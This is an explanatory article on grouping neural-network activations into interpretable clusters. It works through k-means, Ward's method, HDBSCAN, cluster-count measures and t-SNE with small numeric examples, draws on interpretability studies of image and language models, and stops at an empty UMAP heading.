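# Clustering model activations into groups that people can interpret

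## Activations, clusters and why people need them grouped

Activations are the numbers a neural network computes between its input and its output. Clustering techniques sort similar sets of activations into groups, so that people can examine the groups instead of the raw numbers. These techniques are part of interpretability, the study of how trained models arrive at their outputs. Researchers apply them to image classifiers, speech systems and language models, usually to find out which inputs produce similar activations or which parts of a model respond to the same things.

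### From a neuron to a table

A neural network computes its output in steps called layers. Each layer consists of units, or neurons. A neuron multiplies each number it receives by a weight set during training, adds up the results and passes on the total. In many networks, it passes on zero if the total is negative. This output is the neuron's activation, which *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018), an article on visual tools for inspecting image classifiers, describes as "the amount a neuron fires".

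A picture of only two pixels is enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose the left pixel has a brightness of 0.9 and the right pixel 0.2, and the layer has four neurons. Neuron A subtracts the right pixel from the left and gets 0.7. Neuron B subtracts the left from the right, gets -0.7 and passes on 0. Neuron C takes the average, 0.55. Neuron D subtracts half of the right pixel from the left and gets 0.8. The list (0.70, 0, 0.55, 0.80) is the activation vector of that layer for that picture. Three more pictures give three more vectors, and together they make a table:

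| Picture (left, right) | Neuron A | Neuron B | Neuron C | Neuron D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (0.9, 0.2) | 0.70 | 0 | 0.55 | 0.80 |
| 2 (0.8, 0.1) | 0.70 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| 3 (0.1, 0.9) | 0 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 4 (0.2, 0.8) | 0 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0 |

Real tables have the same shape, but a row may stand for only part of an input. Many image networks run the same neurons on every patch of a picture, so one picture yields a grid of vectors. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* describes such a layer as a cube. Two sides give the position in the picture, and the third gives the channel, a detector that the network repeats at every position. Flattening the cube produces a table with one row per position and one column per channel.

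In a language model, a row usually stands for a token, the unit of text that the model reads. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) defines an activation as the vector at one layer and one token position. "Activation" can therefore mean a single number in work on images and a whole list of numbers in work on text, so "activation vector" is clearer. Tokens are often shorter than words. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an open language model from Meta, splits "Colosseum" into four tokens, so the word adds four rows to every layer's table.

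The tables soon become too large for a person to read. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (2019), which introduced a kind of map of an image classifier's activity, takes one vector from each of one million images. Each vector has 512 numbers, so the sample contains 512 million numbers for a single layer, which would take about 16 years to read at one per second, day and night. The sample includes only one of the hundreds of patches in each image. Taking two hundred patches per image would bring the count to about 100 billion.

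Reading a few activation vectors closely answers a narrower question than studying many together. In *A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition*, Wan, Gao and colleagues (2025) distinguish three kinds of explanation. Local explanations concern one decision, semi-local ones concern what a class of samples shares, and global ones concern the model's whole decision logic. A single activation vector supports only a local explanation. Semi-local and global explanations require combining many vectors, and clustering is one way to do that.

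### Clusters of rows and clusters of columns

Each row of the table also gives the position of a point in activation space, which has one axis per neuron. With two neurons, the points could be plotted on a sheet of paper. Nobody can picture a space with four axes, or 512, but distance is calculated the same way as on paper. Inputs that produce similar activity lie close together in this space.

The straight-line distance between two vectors is found by subtracting them number by number, squaring the differences, adding the squares and taking the square root. Pictures 1 and 2 differ by 0.10 on neuron C and 0.05 on neuron D, so the distance between them is √(0.10² + 0.05²), or about 0.11. Pictures 3 and 4 are 0.20 apart. Each picture in one pair is more than 1.1 from each picture in the other. The four pictures therefore form two clusters, one of pictures that are brighter on the left and one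 of pictures that are brighter on the right.

A clustering algorithm takes the table, a rule for measuring distance and, often, the number of groups to make. It returns a group number for each row. For the four pictures and two groups, the output would be 1, 1, 2, 2. The output 2, 2, 1, 1 would mean the same thing, since the numbers only show which rows belong together. Some algorithms also return each cluster's centroid, which is the average of its vectors. For pictures 1 and 2, the centroid is (0.70, 0, 0.50, 0.775). The output doesn't describe what the members of a cluster have in common, so a person or another program has to look at them and supply a description such as "brighter on the left".

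The columns of the same table can also be clustered. Column A holds 0.70, 0.70, 0 and 0, and column D holds 0.80, 0.75, 0 and 0. These two neurons respond to the same pictures by nearly the same amounts, so an algorithm that compares columns would group A with D and leave out B and C. Clustering columns groups parts of the model, whereas clustering rows groups inputs, patches or tokens. The two are easy to confuse once the clusters are labelled, because a cluster called "dogs" could be a set of pictures (rows) or a set of neurons (columns).

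Many researchers now train an auxiliary model, such as a sparse autoencoder, to find learned features, which are directions in activation space that are often easier to describe than a single neuron. There are so many of these features that they need grouping too. *ConceptViz* (2025), a visual tool for exploring language models, organises thousands of them into 10, 30 or 90 clusters, depending on how much detail the user wants.

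### Cognitive load

People need activations grouped because they can hold only so much in mind at once. Cognitive load is the amount a person must hold in mind to do a task. *Cognitive Load Measurement Methods for Usability Testing* (Darejeh, Marcus and colleagues, 2026) divides it into an intrinsic part, which comes from the complexity of the subject, and an extraneous part, which comes from how a design presents the subject. A raw table of activations imposes a lot of both, because the network is complicated and the reader has to do sorting that a computer could do. Clustering removes the sorting, but it lowers the intrinsic load only by replacing the network with a simpler summary. A reader who understands 20 groups understands that summary, which may or may not be a good guide to the network.

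Psychologists explain the benefit of grouping through chunks, sets of items that a person remembers as one. Gilchrist (2015), in *How should we measure chunks?*, gives the example of the letters AWOLNASAMIA. Someone who knows none of the acronyms has to remember eleven items, while someone who recognises AWOL, NASA and MIA has to remember only three. How much grouping helps therefore depends on what the reader already knows. A reader can treat a cluster as a chunk straight away if it shows something familiar, such as dog snouts, but a label like "cluster 14" is one more thing to memorise.

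Replacing a million points with 20 groups leaves far less to keep track of, but 20 is still more than anyone can hold in mind at once. The traditional figure for working memory is seven items, give or take two. *Colors, characters, locations, and shapes* (Superbia-Guimarães and Cowan, 2026) puts it at about three or four items or well-learned chunks. A display of 20 groups therefore has to keep them in view so that the user can compare a few at a time without memorizing the rest. In the paper's experiments, people recalled more when items of one kind appeared next to each other than when they were scrambled among others. Merely belonging to the same kind was not enough. A sound grouping may therefore give users little help if the screen scatters its members among unrelated items.

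Combining clusters from several layers again increases how much people have to interpret. *Cluster Paths* (Kroeger and Bindschaedler, 2025) describes each input by its cluster in each successive layer, and uses the product of the layers' cluster counts as a measure of the burden on the reader. For example, three layers of 20 clusters each allow 8,000 combinations.

Direct evidence that grouping makes explanations easier to understand is mixed, and much of it comes from other kinds of explanation. *The Dual Role of Abstracting over the Irrelevant in Symbolic Explanations* (Saribatur, Langer and Schmid, 2026) reports an experiment with 99 people on explanations built from logical rules. Clustering details made answers more accurate, but people answered faster only when the explanations also left out irrelevant details. For neural networks, Lincroft and colleagues point out that almost none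 of the evidence about how users read interpretability output comes from tools that expose a model's internal mechanism.

Every grouping also loses information. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* describes this as a trade-off between reducing things to human scale and preserving information. In the two-pixel example, the centroid of pictures 1 and 2 gives neuron C a value of 0.50, although the pictures themselves have 0.55 and 0.45. Suppose the network's output is "bright" whenever neuron C exceeds 0.48. Pictures 1, 3 and 4 then count as bright and picture 2 does not, so the average has erased the only difference that matters to the output. The left and right groups are real and easy to name, but they don't determine the network's output.

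### Three questions about any group

Whether a group exists in the activations, whether people can describe it and whether the model uses it are separate questions. A group exists if its members are closer to one another than to everything else in the full activation space. Coherence is how easily someone can give one description that fits all the members. Faithfulness is how closely a grouping matches the distinctions that the model uses to produce its output.

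A grouping can be distinct, easy to describe or important to the result without being all three. Suppose half the students in an exam wrote in blue ink and half in black. The two groups are distinct and easy to describe, but the examiner ignores the ink. A pass mark of 50 decides who passes and is easy to state, but the scores run smoothly from 20 to 90, with no gap at 50 to separate two natural groups. The examiner ranks the outstanding essays far above the rest and gives them the top grade, but cannot say what they have in common.

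Clusters in a network's activations need the same caution. An algorithm set to return 20 clusters will return 20 even if the points are spread uniformly. *Explainable AI in Speaker Recognition* (2026) also warns that groups visible in a low-dimensional plot may not exist in the original space.

Describing what a model detects is also difficult, because a short phrase can leave out a lot. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* gives the example of GoogLeNet, an image classifier with several detectors for floppy ears, which appear to differ in the droopiness and length of the ear and in what surrounds it. The article adds that a network may learn abstractions for which people have no words.

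Use is the hardest of the three to read from a plot. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) discusses a small network that learned to report two properties of its input, one simple and one complicated, and reported both correctly on new inputs. In the layer just before the output, the simple property accounted for over 50% of the variation in the activations and the complicated one for about 5%. When plotted along the directions of greatest variation, the activations formed clear clusters by the simple property, and the complicated one had no visible influence. Someone looking at this plot would reasonably conclude that the network computes only the simple property, even though it computes both. The network and its task were artificial, but the paper reports similar biases in transformers, the type of network behind most language models, and in convolutional networks,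 which are common in vision.

Lincroft and colleagues distinguish observational techniques, which read a model's internal state to show what it represents, from interventional techniques, which change an activation and measure the effect on the output. Clustering is observational, so finding out what a model uses takes an interventional method. Kroeger and Bindschaedler accordingly describe their clusters as statistical correlation, not a causal guarantee.

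### From recording to test

A group on a screen is the product of several stages, each involving a choice that the user may never see. First, someone picks a layer and a set of inputs and records the activations. Anything those inputs fail to trigger is missing from the later stages. The recorded activations are then clustered using a chosen distance and often a chosen number of groups. Finally, a layout step places the items on a flat screen, usually by projecting hundreds of dimensions down to two. The order can vary. An activation atlas, for example, lays out its million vectors first and then groups them by the squares of a grid.

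A summary then represents each group. It may be a centroid, a few typical examples or an image generated to match the average, and it hides the variation within the group. A label replaces the summary with a few words, such as "brighter on the left". Many tools stop there, with groups that a person can read and describe to others. In the last stage, a researcher tests the groups by changing the activations that distinguish one from another and checking whether the output changes. In the two-pixel network, setting neurons A, B and D to zero would erase the difference between left and right, but the network would still classify every picture as bright or not bright exactly as before.

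## How activation vectors are sorted into groups

The two-pixel network had one layer, four neurons and two obvious groups. With a real network, someone has to choose a layer, a position in the picture or text, a scale for the activations, a distance measure, an algorithm and usually a number of groups. Each choice can change which items end up in the same group.

### Layer and position

The same input can be grouped with quite different inputs at different layers. Bäuerle, Jönsson and Ropinski (2022), in *Neural Activation Patterns (NAPs)*, grouped images by the activity they produced in image classifiers. In ResNet-50, a picture of a moving van was grouped with objects in nature at one layer, with vehicles at a later layer, and with other moving vans at the output. Early layers generally gave fewer groups, and those groups were harder to interpret. The paper suggests that early layers respond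 to things like colours and line segments, and few images share the same mixture of these, whereas a few features from later layers, such as grass, fur and dog snouts, can characterise a whole type of image.

An image network produces a separate activation vector for each patch of an image, so to group whole images, a researcher has to reduce each neuron's grid of activations to one or two numbers. Suppose a neuron's activations at four positions are 8, 0, 0, 0 in one image, 2, 2, 2, 2 in a second and 8, 8, 8, 8 in a third. The maximum is 8 for both the first and third images, even though the feature appears in only one patch of the first and fills the third. Using the mean separates those two, but gives 2 for both the first image and the second, where the feature is faint but appears everywhere. The mean and standard deviation together distinguish all three.

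Bäuerle and colleagues saw the effect in Inception V3, another image classifier. Using the maximum grouped images with an artificial white background with images that merely contained white areas. When they used the mean, the white-background images split into three groups, and adding the standard deviation put most of them into one. They found fewer groups when they kept every position separate, so that an animal at the top of a picture differed from the same animal at the bottom.

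Vision transformers cut an image into patches and process the patches as tokens, so researchers must also choose whether to cluster single tokens or averages of several. *Beyond Scalars* (Vielhaben, Bareeva and colleagues, 2024) averaged blocks of 4 × 4 neighbouring tokens and kept one block per image, favouring the centre. Things that usually appear near the edge of a photograph were therefore less likely to form a group. In a language model, clustering each token separately gives groups of words and word pieces, while averaging over each sentence first gives groups of sentences.

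### Scale and distance

If one neuron's activations range from 0 to 1 and another's from 0 to 10, the second will dominate any straight-line distance between activation vectors. Bäuerle and colleagues therefore divide each neuron's activations by the largest absolute value that the neuron reaches on any input. They argue that the next layer's weights can rescale the numbers, so a 1 from the first neuron may matter as much as a 10 from the second. Dividing also leaves zero at zero, which preserves the difference between an inactive neuron and an active one. But it gives a neuron that barely responds to anything the same range as one that responds strongly.

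Other researchers rescale the rows of the table instead of the columns, so that every activation vector has length 1. This can change which vectors are grouped together. For example, the vectors (3, 4) and (30, 40) are 45 apart, while (4, 3) is only 1.4 from (3, 4), so an algorithm would group (3, 4) with (4, 3) and leave (30, 40) on its own. The first two vectors have lengths 5 and 50, and dividing each by its length turns both into (0.6, 0.8). The distance between them is now zero, while (4, 3) has become (0.8, 0.6) and is 0.28 away, so the algorithm would group (3, 4) with (30, 40) instead.

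When vectors are scaled to length 1, ordinary distance ranks pairs by angle alone, because the squared distance between two vectors is 2 − 2 cos θ, where θ is the angle between them. *Beyond Linear Concepts* (Specht, Krey and colleagues, October 2026), a study of language models, scales every vector this way before grouping.

Whether to normalise the vectors to equal length depends on whether the network uses their length. In the two-pixel network, picture 1 had brightnesses of 0.9 and 0.2. A picture ten times dimmer, with brightnesses of 0.09 and 0.02, produces exactly one tenth of the activity in every neuron, so normalising makes the two vectors identical. But the network's output was "bright" whenever neuron C exceeded 0.48, which it does for picture 1 and not for the dimmer picture. Normalising would therefore put the two pictures in the same group even though the network gives them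 different outputs.

### k-means

The most widely used clustering algorithm is k-means, which represents each of K groups by a centre. Schubert (2022), in *Stop using the elbow criterion for k-means*, gives its objective as the sum of squared errors:

SSE = Σₓ min_c ‖x − c‖²

The formula adds up the squared distance from each vector x to its nearest centre c. The standard algorithm assigns every vector to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of the vectors assigned to it, and repeats these two steps until the assignments no longer change.

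The numbers 1, 2, 3, 10, 11 and 12 have an obvious gap. Suppose K is 2 and the starting centres, badly chosen, are 1 and 2:

| Round | Centres | First group | Second group | SSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 and 2 | 1 | 2, 3, 10, 11, 12 | 246 |
| 2 | 1 and 7.6 | 1, 2, 3 | 10, 11, 12 | 41.68 |
| 3 | 2 and 11 | 1, 2, 3 | 10, 11, 12 | 4 |

In the first round, every number except 1 is nearer to the second centre, which moves to the average of its five members, 7.6. The numbers 2 and 3 are now nearer to the first centre, so they switch groups. The centres then move to 2 and 11. No number switches again, so the algorithm stops with the right answer.

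K-means also splits the whole numbers from 1 to 12 into two groups, although there is no gap between them. Starting from centres 1 and 2, the algorithm stops with 1 to 5 in one group and 6 to 12 in the other. The centres are then 3 and 9, and 6 stays in its group because it is equally far from both and the algorithm doesn't move a number when there is a tie. Starting from 1 and 12, the algorithm stops with 1 to 6 and 7 to 12. This second split is better, with a sum of squared errors (SSE) of 35 instead of 38, but the algorithm cannot reach it from the first. The boundary depends on the starting centres because the data have no gap that would determine it.

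Schubert points out that k-means always returns exactly K clusters, which gives a false impression of success. Its objective suits groups that are roughly round and similar in size. Schubert's examples of failure include long, slanted clusters, curved clusters, and a wide cluster close to a narrow one. Nobody can check by eye whether groups in a space of hundreds of dimensions have those shapes.

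### Ward's method

Ward's method builds groups from the bottom up. Every item starts as its own cluster, and at each step the algorithm merges the two clusters whose union increases the SSE least. For clusters A and B with n and m members, the increase is

nm / (n + m) × ‖centroid of A − centroid of B‖²

Suppose the values 1, 2, 3, 10, 11 and 12 start as separate groups, and we measure how much each merge increases the sum of squared distances from the values to their group means. Merging 1 with 2 increases the sum by 0.5, as does merging 10 with 11. Adding 3 to the first pair increases it by 1.5, as does adding 12 to the second. The last merge joins the two groups of three and increases it by 121.5. The merges form a tree, and the sudden jump is a good reason to cut the tree just before the last merge.

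A user can read any number of groups off the tree without choosing the number beforehand, a practical advantage noted in *Classification of realisations of random sets* (2025). But the algorithm never undoes a merge. If it takes ties from left to right, the numbers from 1 to 12 first form six pairs and then three groups of four. The next merge joins the two lower groups, leaving 1 to 8 and 9 to 12. This is a third way of splitting the same evenly spaced numbers, with an SSE of 47. The result can also depend on the software, since Murtagh and Legendre (2011) found in *Ward's Hierarchical Clustering Method* that common packages implement the method differently.

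### HDBSCAN

K-means and Ward's method assign every item to a group. HDBSCAN (Hierarchical Density-Based Spatial Clustering of Applications with Noise) groups points in dense regions and may leave the points outside them unassigned. In *Accelerated Hierarchical Density Clustering*, McInnes and Healy (2017) distinguish partitioning, which assigns every point to a group, from clustering, which finds only the subsets that naturally belong together. They want an algorithm for exploring data to give some indication when the data contain no clusters.

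Adding the number 20 to 1, 2, 3, 10, 11 and 12 shows how it works. A point's core distance is the distance to its k-th nearest neighbour, so it is small in crowded regions. With k set to 2, the core distance is 1 for the number 2, and 9 for the number 20. The algorithm then replaces ordinary distance with mutual reachability distance:

d′(x, y) = max{core(x), core(y), d(x, y)}

The numbers 12 and 20 are 8 apart, but their mutual reachability distance is 9 because 20 is so isolated.

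Next, the algorithm links all points that lie within a threshold of each other and gradually lowers the threshold. At 9, all seven numbers form one group. Just below 9, the number 20 is no longer linked to the others, and the algorithm drops it because the minimum group size in this example is 3. Below 7, the link between 3 and 10 breaks, leaving two groups of three, which both meet the minimum. Below 2, these groups split up too.

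The algorithm then selects which groups to report. It measures density as λ, which is 1 divided by the threshold, and adds up the range of λ over which each member stays in the group. The total is the group's stability. Each group of three lasts from λ = 1/7 to λ = 1/2, so its stability is 3 × (1/2 − 1/7), or about 1.07. The undivided set has a stability of about 0.97, less than the two small groups' combined 2.14, so the algorithm reports the two small groups and leaves 20 unassigned. K-means with two groups would put 20 with 10, 11 and 12 and move their centre to 13.25, which is larger than three of the four members.

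With the same settings, HDBSCAN never finds two groups in the evenly spaced numbers. The end points leave the group when the threshold falls below 2, and the other ten numbers all separate at once when it falls below 1. Users still have to choose k and the minimum group size, and a larger minimum makes small groups disappear.

### How many groups

For k-means, a user has to supply K, and for Ward's method a user has to decide where to cut the tree. The elbow method plots the SSE for each K and looks for a bend, after which extra groups bring little improvement. One of several formulas for the bend that Schubert collects is

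(SSE_{K−1} − SSE_K) / (SSE_K − SSE_{K+1}) − 1

The silhouette score compares how well each item fits its own cluster and the nearest other one. Sträng and Dinh (2025), in *An upper bound on the silhouette evaluation metric for clustering*, define it for item i as

s(i) = (b(i) − a(i)) / max{a(i), b(i)}

Here a(i) is the item's average distance to the other members of its cluster, and b(i) is its average distance to the members of the nearest other cluster. An item alone in its cluster gets a score of 0. Otherwise, a score near 1 means the item is much closer to its own cluster than to any other, a score near 0 means it is about equally close to two clusters, and a negative score means it is on average closer to another cluster. For the number 1 in the group 1, 2, 3, a is 1.5 and b is 10, so s is 0.85. Users typically compute the average score over all items for several values of K and keep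 the K with the highest average.

The table gives both measures for the best split of each set of numbers:

| K | SSE, with gap | Silhouette, with gap | SSE, evenly spaced | Silhouette, evenly spaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 125.5 | undefined | 143 | undefined |
| 2 | 4 | 0.85 | 35 | 0.57 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 0.50 | 15 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.17 | 8 | 0.45 |

Both measures correctly indicate two groups for the numbers with a gap, but they also indicate two for the evenly spaced numbers, which have no real groups. For the evenly spaced numbers, the bend formula gives 4.4 at K = 2 and 1.9 at K = 3. The silhouette score is also highest at K = 2, where it reaches a fairly high 0.57. The silhouette score can never indicate a single group, because calculating b(i) requires a second cluster.

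Schubert found the same problem on larger invented data sets. The elbow plots looked similar whether the points formed three separate clusters, a single bell-shaped cloud or a uniform spread. Every automatic version of the elbow rule that he tried failed on the uniform points, and using the silhouette score to choose the number of groups split them into four. The elbow rule is unreliable partly because the plot's two axes have unrelated units, so stretching the plot can create or remove an apparent bend. He recommends other criteria, including the gap statistic, which compares the SSE with what uniform random data would give, although it also failed to identify the uniform points as unclustered.

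Data with real clusters can also have more than one reasonable number of groups. One of Schubert's data sets contained 25 blobs, some of them touching. The silhouette score was highest at 21 groups, which merged touching blobs. His own measure improved most at 8 groups and for the last time at 25. He considers both numbers useful, 8 for the broad structure and 25 for the detail, and concludes that cluster analysis has no single optimum.

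According to *When Does the Silhouette Score Work?* (2025), the silhouette score favours a few large clusters when the true ones are only weakly separated, and it undervalues irregular shapes. Sträng and Dinh add that the highest attainable average is often far below 1. A score of 0.29 looks poor, but it is nearly the best possible if no grouping of the data can exceed 0.30. In *Shortcomings of silhouette in single-cell integration benchmarking*, Rautenstrauch and Ohler (2025) found silhouette-based measures unreliable in cell biology because the data typically violate their assumptions. In *Analyzing Encoded Concepts in Transformer Language Models*, Sajjad, Durrani and colleagues (2022) found both the elbow method and the silhouette score unreliable for word vectors and set the number of clusters to 1,000 by hand.

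Another approach is to compare the groups with a second grouping, such as human categories or the result of another run. The Rand index is the share of pairs that the two groupings treat alike:

Rand index = (pairs together in both + pairs apart in both) / all pairs

The numbers 1 to 12 form 66 pairs. The two k-means splits disagree only about where 6 belongs, which affects its 11 pairs with the other numbers. They agree on the other 55 pairs, so the index is 55/66, or 0.83.

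The Rand index can also be high when two groupings have little in common. Suppose one grouping of 12 items pairs 1 with 2, 3 with 4 and so on, and another pairs 2 with 3, 4 with 5 and so on, with 12 joined to 1. No two items are together in both groupings, but both separate 54 of the 66 possible pairs, so the index is 0.82. *AICCA* (2022), an atlas of cloud types, warns that the index tends to rise with the number of clusters, K, which makes it a poor guide for choosing K.

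The adjusted Rand index subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

Adjusted index = (Rand index − expected value) / (1 − expected value)

Chance is usually defined by shuffling items while keeping group sizes fixed. Under that definition, the two k-means splits score 0.66 and the two sets of pairs score −0.10. But *The Impact of Random Models on Clustering Similarity* (2017) shows that the expected value depends on which random groupings count as chance. One alternative keeps only the number of groups fixed. Even a perfect score would show only that two groupings match, which can happen when two runs settle on the same arbitrary boundary.

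### Density clustering in image networks

Bäuerle and colleagues chose HDBSCAN because nobody knows in advance how many patterns a layer contains. They kept the default minimum of five images per group and reported the smallest branches of HDBSCAN's tree of groups, which gave finer groups than its stability rule. For the large classifiers, they generally used 1% of the 1.2 million training images in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs.

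Some of the groups were informative. In a small network that recognises handwritten digits, the first layer already separated images of the digit 1 into left-leaning, upright and right-leaning groups. In ResNet-50 V2, one group in a late layer came from pictures of people holding fish. Almost all the training pictures of tench show someone holding the fish, so the classifier may have learned the surroundings instead of the animal, though the grouping did not test this.

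The researchers also removed the names from a selection of groups and asked eight machine-learning practitioners to give each group a short title. The practitioners largely agreed. For a series of groups leading to a yellow butterfly, for example, most chose titles like "winged animals", then "butterflies", then "yellow butterfly". This small, informal study is evidence of the groups' coherence but provides little evidence of their faithfulness. The researchers caution that a concept people agree on may not reflect what the model detects.

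The groups also depended on the sample. More images generally produced more and finer groups, and a group of night scenes appeared in the training images but not in the test images. A group may therefore be missing only because the sample contained too few examples of it.

Bäuerle and colleagues clustered the high-dimensional vectors directly because they thought projecting them to two or three dimensions would lose too much information. Vielhaben and colleagues, whose vectors had 768 numbers, judged density clustering infeasible at that size, so they first reduced the vectors to 50 numbers with UMAP, a method designed to keep neighbouring points together. UMAP does not fully preserve density, which HDBSCAN measures, so the groups found in the reduced space may differ from those in the original space.

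Vielhaben and colleagues compared their density clustering method with k-means in four vision transformers. They assumed that a layer's groups should resemble those of an adjacent layer more than those of a distant one, and checked how often this held. For the token that summarises the whole image, it held for 75% to 100% of layers with their method and 50% to 91% with k-means. The gap was smaller for tokens from image patches. The result favours density clustering for comparing layers, but it doesn't show which groups people would understand better.

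### Nine language models

Specht and colleagues applied the same method to nine checkpoints, which are saved versions of a model: GPT-2, two versions of Llama-3.1-8B, three sizes of Qwen3 and three stages in the further training of Tulu 3, a model built on Llama. They ran 5,000 sentences through each model and sampled 100,000 token positions, the same ones at every layer. They scaled each vector to length 1, reduced it to 50 dimensions with UMAP and grouped the results with HDBSCAN, using a minimum group size of 50.

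The method found 9,398 groups across the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 11,496 across the 36 layers of Qwen3-8B, or roughly 300 per layer in each model.

Coverage, the share of tokens that HDBSCAN placed in a group, had a median of 0.4469, so more than half of the tokens typically belonged to no group. It fell from about 0.65 in early layers to about 0.4 in later ones. The paper describes this coverage as substantial because coverage for vision models is typically about 0.2.

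The groups that formed were only moderately distinct. Density-based clustering validation compares the density within clusters with the density between them, on a scale from −1 to 1. The median score was 0.2743 for language models, compared with about 0.5 for vision models. Language models had higher coverage than vision models, but their groups were less clearly separated.

Reducing the activations to 50 dimensions with UMAP also changed the distances between them. The typical error was 10 to 12 times the average original distance in early layers and 3 to 4 times in later ones. Part of this error is a difference in units, because UMAP uses its own scale, and the error does not measure how many neighbours changed. Still, distances in the reduced space cannot be treated as distances in the model.

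To compare two layers or models, Specht and colleagues use a concept-based alignment score. HDBSCAN can give each token a degree of membership in every group, from 0 to 1, and these degrees need not add up to 1. If Pᵢ is the list of memberships for token i, the similarity of tokens i and j is

s_P(i, j) = 1 − ½ ‖Pᵢ − Pⱼ‖₁

The double bars with the subscript 1 mean the sum of the absolute differences. The score compares this similarity with the corresponding one in the second grouping, Q:

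Alignment(P, Q) = 1 − average over all pairs of |s_P(i, j) − s_Q(i, j)|

If every token belongs fully to one group, two tokens have a similarity of 1 when they share a group and 0 otherwise. The score is then the ordinary Rand index. Groups do not have to be matched between models, because the score compares only the similarities between tokens.

A layer's best match was an adjacent layer 99.7% of the time, on average across the nine checkpoints. Simpler measures did almost as well or slightly better on that test, but the alignment score separated adjacent layers more clearly from the rest. Qwen models of different sizes had similar groups at similar depths, but Llama and Qwen matched only weakly. The stages of Tulu 3 scored above 0.8 against one another at most layers, which suggests that most groups form before the later training.

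These scores are easier to interpret as comparisons than as absolute values. The formula doesn't correct for chance, so its scores, like the Rand index, tend to rise when there are many groups. It also gives two tokens that belong to no group a similarity of 1, even if they have nothing else in common, because both of their membership lists contain only zeros. When 55% of tokens are unassigned, such pairs make up about 30% of all pairs. Actual memberships can be small instead of exactly zero, which weakens the effect, but part of the agreement between two layers may still come from leaving out the same tokens.

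### What the unassigned tokens conceal

If a tool omits the unassigned tokens when it displays one of these layers, then at the median coverage the user sees about 45,000 of the 100,000 tokens, in clusters with nothing between them. The user could conclude that the model sorts language into distinct categories, even though most of the sampled tokens did not fit into any group.

Some of the missing tokens may belong to real groups that the sample barely covers. With a minimum size of 50, a kind of token that appears 40 times in the sample cannot form a group, however similar its vectors are. Vielhaben and colleagues make the same point about images and note that the computation required limits how many vectors they can include. Specht and colleagues took their English sentences from Wikipedia, so language that is rare there, such as casual conversation, is particularly likely to be missing.

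Other tokens may lie on a continuum, like the numbers from 1 to 12, or between two groups. Omitting them makes the boundaries between groups look sharper than they are. Membership degrees can distinguish a token that is 0.4 in one group and 0.3 in another from one that is not close to any group, but a display that shows only the final assignments loses this information.

Comparisons between layers also become harder to trust. If a layer with 65% coverage contains a group of place names and a later layer with 40% coverage does not, the later layer may have stopped distinguishing place names, or their vectors may have spread out too much to meet the density requirement. A user who sees only the groups cannot tell which happened, but being able to look up the missing tokens would at least let them check whether those tokens became unassigned.

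The tokens that HDBSCAN omits may also matter to the output. HDBSCAN selects for density, and nothing in the method connects density with influence on the model's answer. An unusual name in a question may decide the answer because few other tokens resemble it. McInnes and Healy draw unassigned points in grey instead of removing them, so readers can still see how many there are and where they lie. K-means would assign every token to a group, but it would hide the tokens that fit nowhere inside groups whose labels do not describe them.

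## How groups are drawn on a two-dimensional map

K-means and HDBSCAN return a group number for each item, but people usually view the groups as dots on a map. A projection gives each activation vector a position in two dimensions, and users then look for separate clumps of dots.

The simplest projections are linear, like the shadow of an object on a wall. One of these, principal component analysis (PCA), plots the vectors along the two directions in which they vary most, but two directions are often too few. In *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data*, a review of projection methods, De Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues (2025) used a language model to turn 485,900 paragraphs from the Simple English Wikipedia into vectors of 768 numbers. The first two PCA directions captured only 6.6% of the variation, and the topics blurred together on the map. Two non-linear methods, t-SNE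 and UMAP, produced separate clusters for topics such as video games and mathematics.

### t-SNE

Laurens van der Maaten and Geoffrey Hinton introduced t-SNE (t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding) in 2008. It tries to keep neighbours together and gives up on reproducing most distances. The algorithm first turns the distances from each item into probabilities. Seen from item i, the probability of item j is

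p(j|i) = exp(−‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖² / 2σᵢ²) / Σ_{k≠i} exp(−‖xᵢ − xₖ‖² / 2σᵢ²)

For each item i, the probabilities add up to 1, and σᵢ controls how quickly they fall with distance. Users choose a perplexity, which is roughly the effective number of neighbours, and the algorithm adjusts σᵢ separately for each item until every item has that perplexity. Formally, perplexity is the exponential of the entropy, −Σ p log p, so an item with five equally likely neighbours and no others has a perplexity of 5.

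The numbers 1, 2, 3, 10, 11, 12 and 20, which served to explain HDBSCAN, show what this does to an isolated point:

| Item | σ | Perplexity | Neighbours and their probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.97 | 2 (0.59), 3 (0.41) |
| 20 | 2.5 | 1.94 | 12 (0.76), 11 (0.20), 10 (0.04) |

Item 20 is eight times as far from its nearest neighbour as item 1 is from its own, yet t-SNE gives both about two neighbours. HDBSCAN left item 20 out of every group, but t-SNE links it to item 12.

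The algorithm then averages the two directions and divides by the number of items, n, so that all the pairs together add up to 1:

pᵢⱼ = (p(j|i) + p(i|j)) / 2n

Next, it scatters the items on the map, often at random, and computes a matching probability for each pair from their map positions y:

qᵢⱼ = (1 + ‖yᵢ − yⱼ‖²)⁻¹ / Σ_{k≠l} (1 + ‖yₖ − yₗ‖²)⁻¹

This curve has a much heavier tail than the bell curve in the first formula. At a distance of 5, the numerator is 1/26, or about 0.038, while a bell curve with σ = 1 has fallen to about 0.000004. At most three points in a plane can all be equally far from one another, compared with 513 in a space of 512 dimensions. With so little room, some moderately distant items have to move far apart on the map. The curve has a heavy tail to keep the penalty for this small.

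The last step moves the dots to minimise the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets of probabilities:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ pᵢⱼ log(pᵢⱼ / qᵢⱼ)

Separating neighbours increases the total much more than placing distant points together. A pair of neighbours placed far apart on the map, with p = 0.1 and q = 0.01, adds 0.23 to the total. A pair of distant points placed close together, with p = 0.01 and q = 0.1, changes its own term by only about 0.02. The second mistake still increases the total indirectly, because the q values must add up to 1, which leaves less for other pairs.

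The dots in each pair attract each other when p is larger than q and repel each other when q is larger. The dots move a little at a time until these forces balance. Early in the run, standard software multiplies every p by a constant, commonly 12. This step, called early exaggeration, pulls neighbours into tight clumps that can still move past one another. The forces can balance in many arrangements, so two runs from different starting positions may give different maps.

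### UMAP

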